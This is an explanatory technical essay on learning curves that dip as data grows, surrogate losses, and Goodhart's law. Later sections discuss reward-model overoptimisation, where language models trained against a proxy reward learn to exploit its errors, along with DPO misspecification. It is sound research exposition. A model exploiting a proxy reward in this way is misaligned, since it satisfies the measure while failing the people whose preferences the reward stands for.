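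Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, found the same thing in simulations. They tuned the penalty of a least-squares classifier on validation data. On a problem with a peak, the tuning removed the rise from the average curve and cut the average error from 0.198 to 0.147, but on Loog and Duin's dipping problem the average error stayed at 0.49.

Other remedies apply in narrower settings. For example, the two-step logistic and hinge method applies when the inputs are well-behaved, and maximum likelihood with the correct noise model can replace least squares for the time series in which the noise keeps growing.

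### A richer model

Adding x² lets the score pass exactly through −1, 1 and 1 at the three points, so the model is no longer misspecified for squared loss. If the learner picks the smallest coefficients when several fits are equally good, any sample with both classes gives a perfect classifier, and the expected error is 0.5ⁿ. In the invented market, adding x³ similarly lets the score be positive for small upward moves and negative for large ones. The limiting error then falls to 0.30, lower than any straight line can reach.

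The remedy can need much more data than these examples suggest, because their inputs take only a few values and one extra term is enough to fit them. With 20 inputs, a linear score has 21 coefficients, while a score with all squares and products has 231. The standard bounds on sampling error depend on the ratio of training examples to coefficients, so the larger model needs 11 times as many examples for the same bound. For a least-squares fit, the peak in error also moves from about 21 examples to about 231, so an analyst with 250 examples who adds these terms to remove a dip could end up near the peak, with a higher error than before.

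The parabola also has a second threshold, at 27.04, beyond which it predicts −1. No training example lies there, but a new far positive might, and it would be misclassified.

A somewhat richer model may not be enough, and an analyst rarely knows whether a given class contains the best score function.

### Losses with a ceiling

Instead of changing the model, an analyst can limit how much a single example costs. The ramp loss follows the hinge loss up to a ceiling and then stays flat. With the ceiling at 1, it is

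min(1, max(0, 1 − m)).

A mistake at margin −1,000 then adds no more loss than one at margin −1. In the market, any w of 1,000 or more has an expected ramp loss of 0.31, the lowest possible, so the best fit has the right sign.

The ceiling makes the loss non-convex, so a search may never find that fit. Starting from the hinge solution, w = −1, the ramp loss falls steadily as w decreases to −1,000, where it levels off at 0.69. A method that only accepts steps that lower the loss stops there, with the wrong sign for w.

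Capping the squared loss at 1 causes the same problem in the threshold example. The best fit is f(x) = x, with a total loss of 0.05, all from the points at 26. But at the least-squares fit, only the points at 1 have losses above the cap, so they no longer influence the line. A downhill search from there fits the points at −1 and 26 exactly and misclassifies 45% of the data.

A smoother alternative is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(km)), which gets closer to the error count as k grows. *Optimal-margin evolutionary classifier* (2018) describes a method by Tan Nguyen and Scott Sanner that raises k from 2 to 200 and starts each search from the previous solution. According to that paper, the method gets close to the best solution much faster than exact search. It would also solve the threshold example from the least-squares fit, because the points at 26 never pull the line back. In the market example,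 a search that starts at w = 0 still fails. All margins are zero there, so every example has the same slope and the sign argument gives the direction of the first step. The search settles at a negative w with a loss of about 0.50, although a large positive w would lower it to 0.31.

With a convex loss, one can usually prove that a solution is optimal by solving a companion problem called the dual. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) reports that the ramp-loss support vector machine has no well-established dual. An analyst using a bounded loss should therefore try several starting points and compare the resulting training losses.

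### Minimising the number of mistakes

Minimizing the number of training mistakes removes the mismatch entirely. This is easy with one input, because a computer can sort the examples and try every cut-off, but it gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

A standard exact method is integer programming. As Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, explain it, each example i gets a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and the solver minimises

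‖w‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 − M·zᵢ.

If zᵢ is 0, the example must have a margin of at least 1. Setting zᵢ to 1 adds a penalty of λ and removes that requirement, because M is very large. The count therefore also includes correctly classified examples with margins below 1.

To avoid trying all 2ⁿ combinations, the solver repeatedly lets some of the z's be fractions, which gives a lower bound on the objective. When M is large, a tiny fraction is enough to allow any mistake, so the bound is close to zero and rules out almost no combinations. Choi and colleagues show that this relaxed problem is a support vector machine with a very small weight on the hinge loss, one of the losses the method was meant to replace.

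The commercial solver Gurobi, given ten minutes and 20 processor threads, found the proven best answer to 42 of 43 simulated problems with 100 examples, 10 inputs and moderate noise. It solved none of the problems with 50 inputs or with 200 or more examples.

Tighter values of M help a great deal. For the closely related ramp loss, Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía (2024), in *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines*, compute a separate M for each example. They solved a breast-cancer dataset with 683 examples and nine inputs in under three minutes at every penalty setting they tried. Solving time doesn't depend only on size, though. On one simulated dataset with only 160 examples and two inputs, the lower bound was still 52% below the best solution after two hours.

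He and Little (2023) prove, in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, that with D inputs it is enough to check the boundaries that pass through D of the training examples, since a slight tilt puts those examples on whichever side is best. Their program checks these boundaries instead of using a general solver. It found the exact optimum for 975 examples with three inputs, which give about 154 million boundaries, and also for 502 examples with four inputs and 89 with six. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ boundaries. For larger datasets, He and Little use an approximate version.

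Finding the exact optimum does not guarantee fewer mistakes on new data. He and Little cross-validated their method on the six datasets they could solve exactly. It had the highest training accuracy on all six but the highest test accuracy on only four, by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the smallest dataset, with 72 examples, accuracy fell from 82% in training to 61% in testing. They reasonably conclude that exact solutions need not overfit, but gains this small on so few datasets could be chance.

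Choi and colleagues found a clearer benefit in simulations with clustered outliers. With 100 examples and little noise, the hinge classifier's average test error was 9.2%, against 1.2% for the integer program. Without outliers, the integer program's error was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points higher than the hinge classifier's. With 30 inputs, choosing the integer program's settings took about an hour, compared with a second for hinge loss. Their convex approximation reduced the error with outliers to 2.4% in well under a minute, and it handled 1,000 examples with 30 inputs in a few minutes. However, the hinge classifier's average error with outliers was much lower in larger samples, so these simulations show harm from outliers rather than dipping.

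### Keeping an earlier classifier

An analyst who cannot change the model or the loss can still keep the old classifier when a new one is worse. Viering and colleagues automated this choice. Their learner receives data in batches and sets aside part of each new batch for validation. It trains a new classifier on the rest of the batch and all earlier data, and compares the old and new classifiers on the validation examples. It then adds these examples to the training data.

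They compared several rules for switching on the dipping problem, with 150 batches of 50 examples:

| Rule | Error averaged over the curve |
|---|---|
| Always use all the data | 0.49 |
| Switch if the new classifier makes no more validation mistakes | 0.45 |
| Switch only if a significance test favours the new one | 0.38 |
| Choose the sample size by cross-validation | 0.28 |

Under the significance test, the learner almost never switched to a worse classifier, but the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With a 5% test, the probability of no bad switch in n rounds is at least 0.95ⁿ, and this lower bound is below 0.1% for 150 rounds.

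This approach works because it counts mistakes, which takes little computation when there are only a handful of candidates. It doesn't change what the fit converges to as the training data grows. In the threshold example, a classifier trained on a few points at −1 and 1 makes no mistakes, and validation will favour it over every later fit near 1.25. If the early samples all contained far points, there may be no good classifier to keep.

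The significance test can also prevent useful changes. With small validation sets, the learner built by Viering and colleagues stopped switching altogether, and on the peaking problem its average error was 0.208, slightly worse than the 0.198 from always using all the data. Loog and Viering describe later wrappers by other researchers, some of which guarantee a monotone curve without setting aside validation data.

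Choosing between two classifiers takes more validation data when their error rates are closer. In the market, where the candidates have error rates of 0.31 and 0.69, 21 examples are enough to pick the better one 97% of the time. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of cases and differ in error by two percentage points, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,500 examples to detect the difference 80% of the time. Avoiding a small dip may therefore require more data than an analyst has.

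## What does dipping show about optimising a proxy?

A surrogate loss is a proxy for the error rate, and dipping shows that estimating a proxy more accurately can make the result worse. Take the expected error after n examples, e(n), and subtract R_F, the lowest error rate in the model class. The difference has two parts:

e(n) − R_F = [e(n) − e(∞)] + [e(∞) − R_F].

The sampling part, e(n) − e(∞), comes from having only n examples. The objective part, e(∞) − R_F, is the gap between the surrogate optimum and the error optimum, and it comes from minimising the wrong thing. In the invented market the two parts are:

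| n | Sampling part | Objective part | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.262 | 0.38 | 0.118 |
| 11 | −0.312 | 0.38 | 0.068 |
| 51 | −0.227 | 0.38 | 0.153 |
| 201 | −0.050 | 0.38 | 0.330 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.38 | 0.380 |

More data removes only the sampling part of the error. This part raises the surrogate loss, and learning theory usually treats it as harmful, but it can lower the error rate. A learning curve dips exactly when it does so for some n. Collecting more data to remove sampling error may therefore increase the error rate.

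### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exam results, which reflect what students know until the incentive to do well is strong enough that some students cheat.

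Dipping has the same pattern, in which a proxy and a goal improve together at first, and then the goal gets worse while the proxy keeps improving. In the market, the squared loss on new data keeps falling after 11 examples, while the error rate starts to rise.

But the learner minimises its training loss completely at every sample size, so it doesn't optimise harder as n grows. The training loss just becomes a better estimate of the expected loss. Noise also has the opposite effect from the one it has in overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of Goodhart's law where the proxy is the score on a finite sample, so a larger sample is the cure. In the market, the errors in the small-sample proxy help, because a training set without far examples gives w the right sign.

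The market can also show Goodhart's law in its ordinary form. If a learner starts at w = 455 and lowers a fixed proxy, the expected squared loss, in small steps, the loss falls from about 2,080 to 1 while the error rate stays at 0.31. Then w crosses zero, and the error rate jumps to 0.69 while the loss falls from 1 to its minimum of 0.99. The gap between the surrogate optimum and the error optimum causes both this jump and the dip. The learner approaches the surrogate optimum by taking more steps in the jump and by seeing more data in the dip.

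David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used their scheme. The mildest is regressional: the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. The true value then still rises with the proxy, only more slowly, so this can't explain a reversal. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. The descent from w = 455 is closest to this, since a lower loss does no harm until the last 1%. (The other two kinds involve a correlation without the right causal link, and deliberate manipulation of the proxy.)

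### Optimising against a reward model

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured how far this training can go before the quality of the responses starts to fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of those labels.

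The team then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed these curves:

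- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per response. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

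These curves look like upside-down dipping curves, but their horizontal axis is optimisation pressure, with the number of comparisons fixed. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons instead, more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. The reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved beyond that. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

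The two-part split explains why more data helps here. The gold model both supplies the labels and scores the outcome, so the experiment has little objective part beyond what a small proxy cannot represent. More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels may also differ from what people want, but their experiment leaves out that gap, which more labels of the same kind would not close.

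They also found that a penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. It also plots quality against KL divergence.

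Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the peak gold score grows like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose slowly with M, since √(ln M) increases by only 40% over that range.

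Their explanation treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the gain over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. A limit of K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). The useful amount of optimisation pressure therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and pushing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

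The evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak and ln M explains 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M fits that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favour the square root. Aouad and colleagues also use the gold scores to locate each peak, which a developer with only the proxy can't do. Overoptimisation remains possible with 300,000 comparisons, but the best achievable result improves with more data.

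### A geometric account of the rise and fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain why true reward can rise and then fall even when the learner knows the proxy exactly. They study reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. Each policy (a rule for choosing actions) corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Every reward function is linear on this polytope, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest.

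A triangle shows the mechanism. Suppose the policies fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the true reward at a point (x, y) is x, and the proxy is x + y. Training starts at (0.2, 0.2) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first that direction is diagonal, so the true reward climbs from 0.2 to 0.67, where the path hits the sloping side of the triangle. From there the proxy can rise only along that side towards (0, 2), so x falls as y rises. The proxy increases from 1.33 to 2, and the true reward falls to zero.

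Inside the polytope, optimising any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases both. Conflict starts at the boundary, where the true reward can begin to fall each time the path meets a new face. Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds and other small environments, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases.

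Their early-stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the diagonal but only 0.45 along the side. Training therefore stops when it reaches the side, where the true reward is highest on this path.

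The rule can sacrifice a lot of reward because it has to prevent a drop for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the true reward had been y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, continuing would have raised it from 0.67 to 2. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the true angle is larger than θ.

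This account involves no sampling, so it does not describe dipping. A richer class would also not help here, because the polytope already contains every possible policy and the best policy for the proxy is still not the best for the true reward. With a calibrated surrogate loss, a rich enough class does close the gap.

### The closest cases in language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is closest to the linear examples. It skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, using logistic loss. The margin of a comparison is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the rejected response's, all multiplied by β. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited comparisons DPO finds the closest match to the true reward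 among the rewards that the model class can express. Which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so the model class usually can't express the true reward.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the average reward is 1. Nearly all comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins, so training raises θ. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. With unlimited data, the average reward ends up below its starting value.

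Gopalan and colleagues analyse only the limit. For β = 1 and comparisons of A with C alone, the whole curve takes a few lines to work out, assuming that training continues until the loss stops falling:

| Comparisons | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| unlimited | 0.85 |

After one comparison, DPO puts all the probability on a single response, which is A if A won. If C won, which happens 27% of the time, θ falls without limit and all the probability goes to B by luck. With average reward in place of the error rate, this meets the definition of dipping, because the true reward gets permanently worse as the number of comparisons grows, the class is misspecified and the loss is a surrogate. In practice, nobody trains a language model to convergence on one comparison.

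In tests on real models, Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO with a version that adds extra variables to account for the misspecification. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters initially scored 25.4% on a set of exam questions. DPO on unrelated preference data raised the score to 27.1%, while the new version raised it to 39.3%. The gap suggests that misspecification matters in practice. But the tests don't vary the amount of data, so they don't show whether DPO dips on real models.

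Annotators who disagree create a different problem. A standard preference model assumes one reward function for everybody. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that with unlimited data DPO ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, known as the Borda count, and not by their average reward. The result goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which points out that such models give too little weight to a minority with strong preferences. One of Shirali and colleagues' examples has three equally large groups who judge summaries:

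| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Wins against each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.7% and 50% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% and 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.7% and 50% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins slightly more comparisons than it loses. Suppose a learner fits one score to each summary and always produces the summary with the highest score. With few comparisons, each summary is about equally likely to score highest by chance, and the average reward is about 1.22. With 200,000 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, the medium summary scores highest about 96% of the time, and the average reward falls to 1.01.

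So this curve also dips as comparisons accumulate, even though the model is not misspecified in the usual sense, since three scores reproduce all the win rates in the table exactly. The win rates are not what the learner should be maximising. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. They found similar discrepancies in real surveys. On a question about buying electric cars, with 5,101 respondents, the answer with the highest Borda count was not the one with the highest estimated average reward.

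Fine-tuning for mathematics gives a clear case of proxy and goal parting, though not as data grows. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 12,000 problems. They used cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct answer. They measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right:

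| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

They attribute the fall to overconfidence. For example, a model that always solves one of two problems and never the other scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt scores 10% with one attempt, but passes 50% at seven and approaches 100% with more. As training continues, the fine-tuned model puts more probability on its most likely answers, many of them wrong, so further attempts add little.

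In that table, the number of passes over fixed data grows, so it shows too much training on a proxy rather than dipping. They also found that, near the end of the first pass, a training step on unseen problems from the easiest level would already have lowered performance with many attempts. Dipping is therefore conceivable as the amount of data grows, but they did not measure a learning curve over training sets of different sizes.

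The remaining candidate is longer pre-training, which does add data. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More tokens had always made the model better before fine-tuning, but afterwards the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

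Springer and colleagues explain this by growing sensitivity. The longer a model has trained, the more its performance drops when its parameters change by a given amount, even if the change is random noise. Eventually this drop outweighs the gain from extra pre-training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace part of the effect to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. This leaves the model at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so fine-tuning does more damage.

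The resemblance to dipping is only in the shape of the curve. The damage occurs in a later stage of training on different data, and the explanation doesn't involve a surrogate optimum with a high error rate. Tokens and training steps increase together, so the experiments can't show which causes the harm. Nobody knows whether OLMo-1B would recover with far more tokens.

### Do large models make the problem go away?

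The linear examples are useful models of proxy failure because they rule out other common explanations. Nobody manipulates the measure, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the training and test examples come from the same distribution. The failure follows from the loss, the model class and that distribution, and readers can check it by hand. In a large language model, we can rarely tell how much of a decline comes from the proxy, the optimiser or a change in the data.

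One objection is that important systems are not built from one-parameter classifiers. A large neural network can come close to the best score function, and with a calibrated loss the objective part then nearly disappears. The evidence partly supports this objection. TabPFN v2 and CatBoost, for example, hardly ever dip in the database of learning curves. Gao and colleagues found that β, the constant behind the decline in gold score, shrinks steadily as reward models get larger. Springer and colleagues saw no decline from longer pre-training in models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

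A theoretical argument also supports text prediction. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a model gives a response far less probability than it has in the training distribution, which makes the response hard to find by repeated sampling. The paper proves that maximum likelihood makes this failure rare, and does so faster than it reduces cross-entropy. Most of the theory assumes that the model class contains the true distribution. In one of the paper's experiments, on a graph reasoning task, this failure became more common during training while the fit to the training distribution kept improving.

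For classification with a calibrated loss, the objection is mostly right, and it gives good reason not to expect large networks to dip the way a linear classifier does. It doesn't apply to proxies in general, because flexibility only helps a model fit its training labels. In the summaries example, the scores already fit the win rates perfectly, so a bigger model would fit them no better.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make this precise for people with different tastes. They give every response its own free score, let the number of comparisons go to infinity, and compare the average utility that a method achieves with the best possible. If each person supplies one comparison, every method loses at least a factor of

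(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

on some populations, where β now measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Even so, there are populations for which a method can't secure more than about 40% of the best average utility. Standard reward-model training can do much worse once a limit on KL divergence applies, with a loss that grows exponentially in β.
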